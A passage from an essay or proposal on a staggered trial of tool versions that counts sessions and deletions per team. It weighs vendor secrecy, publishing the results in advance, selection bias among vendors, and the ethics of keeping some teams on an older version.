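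A trial of deletions doesn't need such details, so the vendor could keep its methods secret as long as the custodian can publish the numbers of sessions and deletions for each team and period. The contract should commit to publishing these figures before the trial begins, so that nobody can withhold them after seeing the result. Vendors that expect a bad result may still refuse to take part, so the published trials would come mainly from confident vendors. Large customers could reduce this bias by buying only from vendors that take part.

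The ethical objection is that some people must stay on an older, possibly riskier version. If good evidence already shows that one version is dangerous, the trial shouldn't start. Without such evidence, nobody knows which group is worse off, and an ordinary release would expose people to the same uncertainty without a comparison group or a stopping rule. No team in this protocol waits more than ten weeks, and everyone gets security fixes.

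This reply is weaker for people who never agreed to take part, such as patients or customers whose records are in the developers' folders. The custodian could exclude teams that work on such records without reliable backups, but the trial would then give no estimate for the work where a deletion would do the most harm.
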